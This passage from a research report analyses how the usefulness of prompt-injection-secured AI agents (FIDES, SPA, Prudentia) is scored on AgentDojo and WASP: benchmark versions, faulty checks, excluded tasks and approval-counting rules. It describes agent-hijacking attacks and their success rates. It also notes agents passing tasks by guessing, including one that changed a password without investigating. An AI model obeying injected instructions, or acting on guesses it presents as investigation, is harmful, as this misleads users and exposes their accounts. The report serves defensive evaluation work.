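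The larger set changes the average even if every agent behaves exactly as before. Under attack, FIDES with GPT-4o and checks on scores 64.0% in workspace, 37.9% in travel, 56.9% in banking and 41.9% in Slack. If each pair counts equally, the old and new sets give these results (all arithmetic):

| | 629 pairs | 949 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of workspace | 38% | 59% |
| Undefended agent | 70.8% | 68.1% |
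| FIDES with checks | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| Points lost | 18.0 | 11.5 |
| Retained | 75% | 83% |

FIDES appears to improve by almost four points and the undefended agent to get slightly worse because workspace, which now has more weight, is FIDES's best suite under attack and the undefended agent's worst. The calculation assumes that each agent would keep its workspace score against the new goals, which nobody can know without running the agents against them. It still shows that the task mix alone can produce an eight-point difference in retention.

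Benign utility avoids this problem because the number of user tasks hasn't changed. The exception is when a paper keeps the pairs in its attack-free runs, as *Render Before Reading* does.

Readers can sometimes tell from the numbers which version of the benchmark a paper used. The leaderboard gives the May 2024 GPT-4o a utility under attack of 50.08% and an attack success rate of 47.69%, which correspond to 315 and 300 out of 629. The leaderboard result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dated February 2025, also fits whole numbers out of 629. The version Costa and colleagues used is harder to identify because they report 36 attacker goals, while the original version had 27 and the larger one has 35.

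The Inspect version also uses a slightly different set of tasks. Its documentation lists 20 Slack tasks instead of 21, and its published scores of 68.8% for GPT-4o and 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet correspond to 66 and 80 tasks out of 96. By default, it also replaces the workspace suite with a larger one with 42 user tasks and 15 attacker goals.

Two papers can use the same version of a benchmark and still run different pairs. *SecOPD* uses all 949 pairs of version 1.2.1. *Render Before Reading* uses 130 from the same version and tries seven wordings of the attack on each. *SecPO* covers the full suites in its standard tests, but it tests candidate injections on only 80 pairs, none of them from banking.

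### Corrections to the tasks

Changes to how AgentDojo judges a task can affect benign utility as well. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, a copy of the project's release notes, lists fixes to the travel suite and to many of the programs that check whether an agent solved a task. One release fixed a calendar tool that set the wrong end time when an agent moved an appointment. Others fixed the software that connects AgentDojo to particular models, and after one of these fixes the maintainers reran the travel suite for Google's Gemini models.

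These notes don't show how much each fix changed the scores. They also number the software package (such as v0.1.30) separately from the benchmark it contains (such as v1.2). A paper needs to give the benchmark version for others to be able to repeat its test.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* gives the clearest estimate of how much scoring faults can affect results, and it identifies two kinds in the benchmark. Some injections overwrite information that the user's task requires. In one banking task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a file, but the injection replaces the list of services and amounts. An agent that ignores the attacker still can't tell how much to pay, so it fails.

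The other fault is an overly strict check. One Slack task asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The program requires Alice's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sends her the correct summary and another message fails.

The researchers moved the injections so that they no longer destroyed necessary information, and rewrote checks to look for the right content instead of an exact change. For an undefended GPT-4o facing the same kind of attack, the corrected benchmark gives much higher utility:

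| Suite | Original | Corrected | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 78.2% | 86.6% | +8.3 |
| Slack | 65.1% | 84.8% | +19.7 |
| Travel | 50.0% | 58.1% | +8.1 |
| Workspace | 50.2% | 59.4% | +9.2 |
| Average by suite | 60.9% | 72.2% | +11.3 |

The attack success rate barely changed, from 34.2% to 34.3%, so the agent hadn't become better at resisting attacks. Its utility without attacks went from 83.0% to 82.0%, which is well within the reported margin. The faults therefore mainly affected utility under attack.

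The corrections also changed how the defence compared with the baseline. GPT-4o scored 7.1 points more under attack with the Sanitizer than without it on the original benchmark, but only 0.4 points more on the corrected one, and retention fell from 112% to 101%. With Qwen3 8B, the Sanitizer's lead shrank from 7.6 points to 5.7, and with Llama 3.3 70B its deficit grew from 1.3 points to 9.3 (all arithmetic). Part of the defence's apparent benefit came from how the original checks scored the undefended agent.

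The corrected results for Qwen3 32B are unreliable. Several of its workspace scores match GPT-4o's to two decimal places, including the margins of error, which suggests that someone copied them into the wrong rows.

Some of the strict checks may have been right, since Debenedetti and colleagues' definition of utility under attack rules out adversarial side effects. An extra message to Alice may be such a side effect, for example when the attacker's goal is to send her a malicious link. The corrected checks better measure whether the user got what they asked for, but they can pass an agent that also did something for the attacker. Part of the 11-point increase may therefore come from a looser definition of success, and not only from fixing faulty checks.

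### Tools that don't do what they report

A task can have a sensible check and still rely on a faulty tool. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared the description that an agent sees for each tool with what the tool's code actually does. AgentDojo has 25 tools that change something in the simulated environment, such as a booking or a payment. At least five of them didn't behave as described:

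- The tool for editing a scheduled payment can make it recurring but can't stop it from recurring. It reports success either way.
- The tool for updating a user's details has the same kind of fault and ignores some valid changes.
- The car rental tool repeats the end time in its confirmation but doesn't save it in the booking.
- The Slack invitation tool asks for an email address and never uses it.
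- The tool for cancelling a calendar event marks it as cancelled, but the event still appears in the calendar, contrary to the description.

To find out which scores these faults might affect, Bellibatlu and colleagues traced which parts of the environment the scoring programs read. They call a task exposed if its check reads something the faulty tool should have written. 3 of 16 banking tasks were exposed to the fault in the scheduled payment tool, and 19 of 20 travel tasks were exposed to the fault in the car rental tool.

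None of the standard solutions to the 19 exposed travel tasks uses the car rental tool, and 18 of those tasks count as exposed only because the tracing program couldn't determine exactly what their checks read. In banking, four standard solutions use the faulty payment tool, but they change the amount or the recipient, and those functions work. The researchers didn't measure any change in AgentDojo scores and don't claim that a published result is wrong. An agent could still run into one of these faults by solving a task in an unusual way, so the effect on real runs is unknown.

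### Which attack the agent faced

Utility under attack also depends on how the attacker words the injection. Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo's "tool knowledge" attack, which names the tools the agent should call and the arguments it should use. *SecOPD* and *SecPO* used the simpler "important instructions" attack, which claims to be an urgent message that the agent must deal with first. Costa and colleagues' scores for utility under attack would therefore not be directly comparable with those in the other two papers, even if the models and tasks were identical.

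*Indirect Prompt Injections* gives an undefended GPT-4o a utility of 50.0% in its main table, under what the text describes as the important instructions attack, and 60.9% in its detailed results, under the tool knowledge attack. This 11-point gap may have causes other than the choice of attack, because the two sets of results also disagree when there is no attack. With the user's request repeated, for example, GPT-4o scores 85.5% in one and 81.5% in the other.

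The range of possible attacks is much wider than these two. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted most of AgentDojo's standard attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some workspace tasks and tried them on others. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. On a separate set of five attacker goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

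CAISI reports how often the agent obeyed the attacker, but not how often it still completed the user's task. A stronger attack would probably lower an undefended agent's utility further, but it should have less effect on an agent whose software blocks the attacker's actions however the attack is worded. Retention under attack could then rise simply because the testers used a better attack. Other teams can't easily check this because the two institutes haven't made the new attacks public.

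## How are tasks counted that the design cannot carry out?

A secure agent cannot complete some of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, however good its language model is. The benchmark scores these tasks as failures, just like tasks on which the model made a mistake. Leaving out the impossible tasks would raise the score of FIDES with GPT-4o from 52% to as much as 65%.

### Three reasons for a failed task

Some designs cannot carry out certain tasks. The agent in *SPA*, for example, has to plan all its actions in advance. It could not handle a request to do everything due today on a to-do list, an example from Costa and colleagues, because it would have to choose its actions before reading the list.

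In other cases the agent could do the task, but its policy forbids a necessary action. For example, in some banking tasks FIDES reads a file and then cannot make the payment. Costa and colleagues count these as intended failures.

The model can also fail at a task that both the design and the policy allow. In the Slack task where FIDES fetched a list of channels, it didn't need the list because the user had already named the channel. A log of that run would probably show a blocked call, as in the banking tasks, but a better choice of tools would have avoided the block. A count of blocked calls alone therefore can't distinguish failures caused by a strict policy from those caused by the model's poor choice of tools.

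Changing one part of the system at a time gives better evidence. *Kaer* (2026), which tests ways of securing groups of cooperating agents, sorts 14 tasks by the obstacle each one contains. Its own system solved the same 8 tasks with two different models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The unsolved tasks typically depended on information that could only be discovered during the run, such as where the data is stored. That pattern suggests a limit in the design. The model still matters, though, because with DeepSeek-V4-Pro the same system had the lowest utility of the five tested. A rival system, ControlValve, completed more tasks once the researchers removed its rules and kept the rest, so its losses came mainly from those rules.

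### FIDES's three classes of task

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by hand according to what an agent must know before it can act. They call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, solves it whatever the data contains. If S(*d*) is the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is *d*, the condition is that these sets have at least one member in common:

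⋂ S(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible data *d*

Variables make it easier to complete a task with a fixed sequence of calls. For example, an agent can use them to send the top three emails to a colleague without reading them. Summarising the emails first also takes a fixed sequence of calls, but it needs the second model, so Costa and colleagues classify such tasks separately. A request to check the emails for a meeting invitation, and create a calendar event if there is one, is data dependent because the right sequence of calls depends on what the emails say.

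The paper gives the size of each class as a percentage of each suite, which converts to these counts (arithmetic):

| Class | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data independent | 19 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| Data independent, with a query to the second model | 19 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 51 |
| Data dependent | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 20 |

Banking and Slack contain 16 of the 20 data-dependent tasks, although they make up little more than a third of the benchmark.

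The paper's list of task numbers has errors that could mislead anyone trying to remove the same 20 tasks. It puts Slack task 17 in two classes, and for travel and banking it runs one number past the end of the suite.

Other researchers count these tasks differently. *AgentDyn* says that only 6 of the 97 tasks require dynamic planning. By that count, excluding them would remove 6% of the benchmark instead of 21%.

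Whether a task is impossible to express or only forbidden also depends on the design. Costa and colleagues' simplest agent cannot express the task "if there is an invitation, create the event". *SPA*'s agent can write it into a plan in advance, because its planning language has conditions and loops. But the software treats every step inside the condition as dependent on the untrusted email, and it rejects the plan if the calendar tool requires trusted input.

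FIDES has its own partial remedy. The second model can answer with yes or no, or with a choice from a short list, and the main model opens only that answer. In one example, the user wants a hotel booked if its rating is above 4, and the main model receives only the word "true". A policy could accept this because a yes or no leaves almost no room for an injection. Costa and colleagues did not enforce restricted answers in their tests, since most AgentDojo tasks don't need them. If the answers were restricted and the policy trusted them, FIDES might complete some of the 20 tasks.

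*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to agents that operate a computer's screen. It found that better prompts can often make a seemingly data-dependent task data-independent. For example, the plan can include checks of what is on the screen and steps for several possibilities. A task that one paper excludes as impossible may therefore later become possible for the same kind of design.

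### The ideal ceiling

Costa and colleagues use their task classes to estimate how FIDES would perform with a model that never made mistakes. With such a model, FIDES should complete all 77 data-independent tasks, which gives a ceiling of 79%. The ceiling is approximate because FIDES may also complete a data-dependent task if no later call breaks a rule. Comparing the actual score with the ceiling shows how much a better model could still gain under the same rules.

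| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal ceiling | 95.0% | 90.0% | 56.3% | 57.1% | 79.4% |
| FIDES with checks, GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 51.7% |
| FIDES with checks, o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Undefended agent, o1 | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 80.6% |

(The first row and the last column are arithmetic.)

Costa and colleagues claim that FIDES approaches the ideal with better models. This holds for banking and Slack, where FIDES with o1 scores within three points of the ceiling, so a still better model would gain very little there unless the rules or the design changed. In workspace it scores 30 points below the ceiling, but most of that gap has little to do with security, since the undefended agent with the same model solves only 70% of the tasks.

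Workspace also contains avoidable blocks. Switching on the checks lowers FIDES's score with o1 from 77.5% to 64.5%, a loss of 13 points, although only 5% of the suite's tasks are data dependent. The rest of the loss probably comes from runs in which the model took a route that the policy forbids when a permitted one existed. (Some of it may be chance, because the 77.5% has a reported margin of 6.3 points.)

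A ceiling can be wrong about individual tasks. In one workspace task, the agent must return a password reset link from the user's mailbox. The task belongs to the second class by elimination from the published list, so the ceiling counts it as solvable. But according to Costa and colleagues, FIDES fails to return the correct link because its planner cannot distinguish trusted from untrusted senders. A better model wouldn't obviously help unless the software also showed it the labels.

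In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) make the same division between avoidable and unavoidable loss for groups of agents. They simulated tasks of 20 tool calls spread over five agents, without running a language model. To find the avoidable loss, they measured the share of calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one, and subtracted the share in an ideal arrangement where agents pass data directly to whichever agent needs it. With four sensitive calls per task, routing messages through a central agent added about 5 percentage points of avoidable loss, and arranging the agents in a ring added about 3. Some loss remained even in the ideal arrangement. These figures measure how far labels spread, not how many tasks fail, so they can't be compared with an AgentDojo score.

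### Solving a task that should be impossible

The simplest agent in Costa and colleagues' tests, which can only pass hidden text on, should complete at most the 26 tasks in the first class. With GPT-4o and the checks on, it completed about 44. By subtraction, at least 18 of those successes, or two in five, were on tasks it should not have been able to solve. It also scored 44% on the travel tasks, none of which are in the first class.

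Costa and colleagues found several reasons why an agent can pass tasks that its design cannot carry out. In some travel tasks, the model recommended the right hotel without having seen any ratings. In a banking task about the price of a New Year's gift, the description of each transaction was hidden, but only one transaction had taken place on 1 January, and the model guessed that this was the gift. Another banking task asks the agent to pay a bill as it did last month, without giving the details. The correct behaviour is to do nothing, so an agent that gets stuck because it cannot read the data passes. Other tasks pass because AgentDojo's checks are incomplete.

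FIDES also had a success of this kind. In one banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The transactions' amounts and dates were trusted, but their descriptions were hidden. GPT-4o flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening any description, so the conversation remained trusted and the policy check allowed the call. The agent broke no rule, but it had not done the investigation the user would expect.

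With o1, the simplest agent's score fell from 46% to 21%, and its travel score fell from 44% to 4% (with checks on). This may be because o1 more often followed the instruction to stop when it needed to see hidden data. According to the paper's text, this agent did well with o1 on tasks that require reading the data, but the paper's tables suggest the opposite. If o1 was stopping instead of guessing, the lower score reflects better behaviour. Costa and colleagues say they prefer an agent that stops to ask for more information over one that guesses.

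### The arithmetic of exclusion

FIDES with GPT-4o solves about 50 tasks in an average run. Removing the 20 data-dependent tasks from the denominator gives a much higher score:

50 ÷ 97 = 52%
50 ÷ 77 = 65%

The second calculation is correct only if all 50 solved tasks are among the 77. FIDES sometimes solves a data-dependent task, as the password task shows, and any such success must be subtracted from the numerator when its task is removed from the denominator. If five of the 50 were data dependent, the score would be 45 ÷ 77, or 58%. The exact number is hard to determine because Costa and colleagues plot results by class but give scores in their tables only by suite.

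The baseline needs the same treatment. The undefended agent solves about 79 of the 97 tasks and fails 18. How many of the 77 it solves depends on where those failures fall (all arithmetic, assuming that FIDES's 50 successes are among the 77):

| Where the undefended agent fails | Solved out of 77 | FIDES's retention |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 failures among the 77 | 59 | 85% |
| Same success rate for every class within a suite | 61 | 82% |
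| All 18 failures among the 20 excluded tasks | 77 | 65% |

On the full benchmark, retention is 63%. The middle row is the most plausible, because the undefended agent does very well in banking and Slack, where most of the excluded tasks are. The ratio of FIDES's 65% to the undefended agent's 82% on all 97 tasks is 79%, but it compares two different sets of tasks. Determining the actual figure would require published results for each task from both agents.

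### What a single score hides in *SPA*

*SPA* is unusual in reporting the stage at which its runs stop. Its agent has two modes. In the concrete mode, the model receives the list of installed tools and writes a plan that uses them. The abstract mode protects the planner from misleading descriptions from malicious tools. In this mode, a model first describes hypothetical tools that would suit the task, based only on the user's request. The planner writes a plan that uses these hypothetical tools, and a later step tries to match each one to a real tool. If any match fails, the software abandons the request.

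| Mode | Information-flow control | Benign utility | Main reason for stopping before execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete plans | Off | 53.0% | About 19% of runs stop for various reasons |
| Concrete plans | On | 29.0% | The flow check rejects about 53% |
| Abstract plans | Off | 14.1% | Tool matching fails in about 75% |
| Abstract plans | On | 6.7% | Tool matching fails in about 75% |

(Counting every task equally gives 52.6% and 27.8% for the two concrete modes.)

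Most of the runs behind the 6.7% never reached the flow check, so the figure does not show that the security rules are extremely strict. Switching off the check raises utility by 7.4 points with abstract plans, compared with 24 with concrete ones. *SPA* suggests labelling individual fields of a tool's output, or raising the trust level of a value after an explicit check. These changes would help the concrete mode, but the abstract mode first needs a better way to match tools.

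Fixing the tool matching would not recover all the lost runs. The software matches tools before it checks flows, and many plans that now fail at matching would probably fail the flow check. A breakdown like this counts only the first failure in each run, so the share attributed to each cause depends on the order of the steps.

The tasks that fail at matching are also possible, since the tools exist and the concrete mode uses them. The tests ran on GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, with a fixed similarity threshold and at most three candidates for each imaginary tool, and a different setup might succeed. In travel, both abstract versions scored 0%. If a team excluded every task its agent couldn't start, its results would no longer show the abstract mode's main weakness.

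### Papers that leave out tasks or whole suites

Papers often omit some of a benchmark's tasks, and they usually say so. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) says it focuses on the banking suite and gives the numbers of tools, user tasks and attacker goals. *AutoDojo* names the six suites it uses, three from AgentDojo and three from AgentDyn. Workspace, AgentDojo's largest suite, is not among them. *SecPO* lists by number every user task and attacker goal in its smaller test with adaptive attacks.

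Each of these papers had its own purpose, and none appears to have dropped tasks in order to favour a secure agent. Leaving out a suite still changes how much of the test is data dependent. FIDES's published suite scores show the effect (all arithmetic, GPT-4o, weighted by task):

| Suites included | Share of data-dependent tasks | FIDES | Undefended agent | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 21% | 51.7% | 81.9% | 63% |
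| Without workspace | 32% | 46.7% | 86.7% | 54% |
| Banking only | 44% | 52.5% | 98.8% | 53% |
| Workspace and travel only | 7% | 53.0% | 73.3% | 72% |

FIDES's own score stays between 47% and 53%, but its retention varies by 19 points, mostly because the undefended agent scores higher on the banking and Slack suites. Readers can correct for this if they know which suites a paper used and the paper gives a score for each. A list of task numbers, as in *SecPO*, allows a more exact comparison.

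### Which tasks belong in the score?

Excluding tasks that the design cannot carry out makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how well an agent does the tasks open to it. An agent that refuses to pay money on the instructions of an untrusted file is following the policy, and counting that refusal as a failure mixes the strictness of the rules with the skill of the model. The 77 tasks are also the right set for testing whether a new model handles hidden text better than the last one.

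A user, however, gets nothing from a task that the agent correctly refuses. Excluding impossible tasks from the score also rewards designs that can do less. The simplest agent in Costa and colleagues' tests could complete at most 26 tasks. If such an agent solved 25 of them, it would score 96% on its own list and rank above FIDES at 65%, despite completing half as many tasks. The people who built the agent usually decide which tasks are impossible, and they may know the results when they decide.

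*AgentDyn* gives another reason to keep every task. It argues that AgentDojo already overstates the usefulness of defences that follow a fixed plan, because so few of AgentDojo's tasks require a change of plan. All 60 tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark require dynamic planning, so excluding such tasks would leave none to score. Defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their utility on this benchmark.

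Excluding a task is easier to justify when no agent can complete it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* found such cases, in which the injection overwrites the bill that the user wants paid. Removing or repairing these tasks treats every system alike. The objection to exclusion applies to tasks that an undefended agent can do and the secure agent cannot, because they are part of the usefulness lost by adding security.

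Papers should report both scores, with the one for all tasks as the headline. Alongside it belong the numbers solved and attempted in each class, for the secure agent and the baseline, and a list of which tasks are in which class. Readers could then estimate the result for their own work:

expected utility = (1 − *d*) × score on possible tasks + *d* × score on the others

Here *d* is the share of the user's requests that the design cannot carry out or the policy forbids. An agent that solves none of these requests and 65% of the rest has a utility of 52% on AgentDojo's mix of tasks, where *d* is 21%, but only about 32% if half of the user's requests are data dependent. Reports should also list tasks that the policy forbids separately from tasks that the design cannot express, because a person could still authorise an action that the policy blocks, as Kolluri and colleagues' work on human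 approval shows.

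## How should a request for the user's approval be scored?

When a tool call fails the policy check, the software can refuse it or ask the user whether to allow it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 request approval while the agent is working. A benchmark run has no user, so researchers have to decide how a user would have answered. In *Bounded Agents*, that decision alone changed the secure agent's loss by about five points.

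### Ten tasks, scored three ways

The strictest rule, used in *SPA*, treats every blocked action as final. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) applies the same rule to logs of earlier runs, withholding each call that its audit flags and counting the task as failed. According to the paper, this understates usefulness because a live agent might find another way to finish. As evidence, it cites AgentDojo's tool filter, which gave the agent fewer tools. The agent still solved 69.7% of harmless tasks, compared with 67.1% for the undefended agent.

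The most lenient rule assumes that the user approves every request, so asking doesn't lower the agent's score. A third option is to report how many tasks the agent completes with no approvals, with at most one, with at most two, and so on.

The following invented example compares a secure agent, which asks for approval only when a call fails the policy check, with a plain agent, which asks before every action with real consequences. Each number is a count of the approvals an agent needs to solve the task.

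| Task | Secure agent | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Count today's appointments | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Look up a hotel's rating | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Book a hotel the user names | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Send a colleague a set message | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Send a colleague a summary of three emails | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Pay the bill in a file | 1 | 1 |
| 7. Add an emailed invitation to the calendar and reply | 1 | 2 |
| 8. Do the four jobs on an emailed list | 4 | 4 |
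| 9. Move a meeting and tell the guests | Fails after 3 requests | 2 |
| 10. Find and cancel a duplicate payment | Fails | Fails |

The scoring rule decides which agent looks more useful:

| Rule | Secure agent | Plain agent | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approvals | 50% | 20% | 250% |
| At most one per task | 70% | 60% | 117% |
| At most two per task | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| User approves everything | 80% | 90% | 89% |

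A paper could also mix the first and last rows. If it fails the secure agent whenever an action needs approval but lets the plain agent act freely, it compares 50% with 90% and reports a retention of 56%, which is lower than any figure in the table.

### No approvals for one agent, unlimited approvals for the other

Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier papers on secure agents make this mixed comparison. To describe it precisely, they define two measures. Let *v* be the number of tool calls in a run that fail the policy check and would therefore need a person's approval. For the plain agent, every consequential call counts towards *v*. For a set of *n* tasks:

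TCR@*k* = (number of tasks solved with *v* ≤ *k*) ÷ *n*

approval load = sum of *v* over all solved tasks

TCR stands for task completion rate, and the paper's term for approval load is "HITL load", for human in the loop. In the invented example, the secure agent has a TCR@0 of 50%, a TCR@1 of 70% and an approval load of 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The plain agent's load is 12. TCR@∞, which allows unlimited approvals, equals the ordinary AgentDojo score.

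In these terms, the earlier papers report TCR@0 for the secure agent and TCR@∞ for the undefended one, so part of the reported loss comes from giving only the undefended agent a cooperative user.

*RTBAS* (2025), one of the papers that Kolluri and colleagues criticise, had already partly addressed their objection. It describes an agent that asks for confirmation when a call might leak private data, and it reports utility both for a user who blocks every request and for one who allows every request. Scored the same way, an agent that asks before every call gets zero at worst and 91% at best. The two bounds show how much the score depends on the user, but not how many approvals a typical task needs.

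### The AgentDojo experiment

Kolluri and colleagues tested their agent, Prudentia, against FIDES and two versions of the plain agent. One version asks the user for approval before every consequential call, and the other asks only when a call fails the policy check. All the checks use the rules from Costa and colleagues' FIDES paper, which determine what triggers a request. For example, the confidentiality rule rejects an outgoing message if it contains an untrusted link, even when the recipient is allowed to read the rest.

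Prudentia runs on the FIDES software but gives the model more information about the rules. Tool descriptions state which calls need a trusted conversation, and the model must write a plan before it opens a variable. The model can also ask the user to endorse the data hidden in the variable, which means certifying that the data is trustworthy. The conversation then stays trusted after the model reads the data, so later calls need no approval. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

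The model can also decide that neither is necessary. In a published example, the user wants descriptions of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia opens the hidden text without an endorsement, which makes the conversation untrusted. It then finishes without asking for anything, because it only has to show the user the answer.

The researchers ran each experiment five times and reported these averages for two small OpenAI reasoning models (the last column is arithmetic, based on 97 tasks):

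| Model and agent | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@∞ | Approval load | Approvals per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3-mini** | | | | | |
| Plain agent, always asks | 24.3% | 54.4% | 62.5% | 48.2 | 0.80 |
| Plain agent with checks | 35.5% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 32.4 | 0.53 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 60.8% | 64.3% | 18.8 | 0.30 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 | 0.24 |
| **o4-mini** | | | | | |
| Plain agent, always asks | 32.8% | 62.9% | 70.1% | 48.6 | 0.71 |
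| Plain agent with checks | 42.5% | 66.0% | 70.1% | 34.6 | 0.51 |
| FIDES | 53.2% | 68.5% | 75.7% | 36.8 | 0.50 |
| Prudentia | 59.4% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 19.2 | 0.27 |

With o3-mini, the mixed comparison gives FIDES a retention of 80% (50.1 ÷ 62.5). Retention is 206% when neither agent may ask for approval and 103% when both may ask without limit. So Kolluri and colleagues are right that the mixed comparison creates a loss that neither matched comparison shows. But the 206% also depends heavily on the approval limit. If each agent may ask once per task, retention falls to 112%, because 87% of the plain agent's successful runs need one approval or none. A buyer who doesn't mind answering one question per task would see little difference between the two agents.

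The paper's text can mislead readers who don't check the full table in the appendix. After discussing approval loads for o3-mini, it reports that the checks raise the plain agent's TCR@0 by 9.7% and FIDES adds another 10.7%. Those are the percentage-point differences for o4-mini; for o3-mini they are 11.2 and 14.6 points. The paper also reports that both FIDES and the plain agent with checks need 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than the agent that always asks. That holds for o3-mini, but for o4-mini the factors are only 1.4 for the plain agent with checks and 1.3 for FIDES, which needs slightly more approvals.

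The two plain agents have the same TCR@∞, with the same margin of error, for every model tested. Kolluri and colleagues probably ran the agent once and counted its approvals under two different rules. If so, their method guaranteed the finding that checks reduce approvals without lowering the completion rate.

No person took part in the tests. The software let each run continue as though someone had approved the failing calls, so the agent never had to look for another route after a refusal. TCR@0 may therefore be lower than the score the agent would get if those calls were actually blocked. The effect is probably small for FIDES, whose TCR@0 with GPT-4o is 50.3%, close to its score in Costa and colleagues' tests.

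### Results across four models

The appendix also covers GPT-4o and GPT-5. With GPT-4o, Prudentia scores lower than FIDES at zero approvals (42.5% against 50.3%) and has three times the approval load. Kolluri and colleagues focus on reasoning models because these handle hidden variables and security rules better.

With GPT-5, Prudentia reaches 72.7% without any approvals, compared with 72.3% for the plain agent with unlimited approvals. Even the mixed comparison then shows no loss. A better model alone doesn't produce this result, because FIDES with GPT-5 reaches only 57.1% without approvals. (The approval loads of 41.3 for FIDES and 7.3 for Prudentia with GPT-5 cannot be averages of five whole-number counts, so these results probably rest on a different number of runs.)

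FIDES's scores also support the earlier point that better models lose more to the rules:

| Model | FIDES, TCR@0 | FIDES, TCR@∞ | Difference in points (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 56.3% | 6.0 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 64.3% | 14.2 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 75.7% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 78.9% | 21.8 |

FIDES's score rises by almost 23 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 if a user approves its requests, and by about 7 if nobody does. Reporting only TCR@0 would leave out most of the improvement.

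Prudentia's extra planning also costs money. With GPT-4o, the average cost per suite ranges from 3.9 to 6.3 US cents, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 for FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues say they have not yet tried to reduce this cost.

### Two benign tasks on WASP

The paper's second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use a web browser. Its attacks appear in posts on simulated versions of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion site. Prudentia needed no approvals with any of four models, and no attack succeeded. The plain agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site.

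The test has 84 cases, 48 on GitLab and 36 on Reddit, but only two benign tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post. The cases differ mainly in what the attacker wants and how the injection reaches the agent. Neither benign task requires the agent to read untrusted text before choosing its next action, so Prudentia can keep that text hidden throughout. Kolluri and colleagues say this is why Prudentia needs no approvals, and they expect FIDES to perform similarly. The count of zero approvals therefore confirms that the design works as intended on tasks that suit it, but it doesn't measure how often Prudentia would interrupt someone using a browser for more varied work.

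Prudentia also completed more tasks than the plain agent in seven of the eight combinations of model and site, and the same number in the eighth. With o4-mini on Reddit, for example, it completed 63.9% of the cases, compared with 36.1% for the plain agent. But every case contains an attack, and the injected instructions often confused the plain agent. The results therefore measure utility under attack, not how the two agents compare on a harmless website.

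### Requests on failed tasks

Approval load counts only requests made on tasks the agent goes on to solve. An agent can therefore lower its load by failing the tasks that need the most approvals. FIDES with GPT-4o has a load of 7.8, compared with 39.4 for the plain agent with checks, but it solves 15 fewer of the 97 tasks (our calculation).

Dividing the approval load by the number of solved tasks partly corrects for agents that need fewer approvals because they solve fewer tasks. With o4-mini, Prudentia solves slightly fewer tasks than FIDES, which might explain some of its lower load. But it also needs fewer approvals per solved task (about 0.27, compared with about 0.50 for FIDES), so solving fewer tasks doesn't explain the whole difference. Some bias remains because the tasks an agent fails may be the ones that would have needed several approvals.

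The approval load also ignores the requests a user would see before a task fails. In the invented example, the secure agent asks three times during task 9 and then fails. The user has answered nine questions, but the approval load is six. Kolluri and colleagues leave such runs out because a real user would probably reject some calls and stop the agent. They observed that in most failed runs the agent kept repeating calls that failed the policy check. A person would notice this, but only after seeing some of the requests. Prudentia with o3-mini fails about 29 tasks per run. If the user saw one request in each, the total would rise from 16 to 46.

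### One endorsement is not one approval

In Prudentia's instructions to the model, an endorsement and an approval each count as one intervention. The instructions tell the model to seek an endorsement if it expects to make more than one consequential call after reading the data, and otherwise to let the single call go to the user for approval. The model is therefore optimising the same count that the researchers use to judge it.

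The source of Prudentia's reduction in approvals can be calculated from the published TCR@*k* values. With o4-mini, about 15 of FIDES's 36.8 approvals are on tasks that need exactly one, and the other 22 are on seven tasks. Prudentia needs about 11 approvals on single-approval tasks and fewer than 9 on the rest. Roughly three quarters of the reduction therefore comes from tasks that would otherwise need several approvals. On these tasks, an endorsement can replace a series of approvals, although better planning may also contribute to the reduction.

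An approval request shows the user a specific action, such as a payment of a certain amount to a named account. For an endorsement, the user must decide whether an entire email or document is safe for the agent to act on, which means reading it closely enough to spot a hidden instruction. Wrongly approving a payment lets that one payment through. Wrongly endorsing an email is more serious, because its instructions can then influence every later call in a conversation that the software still treats as trusted.

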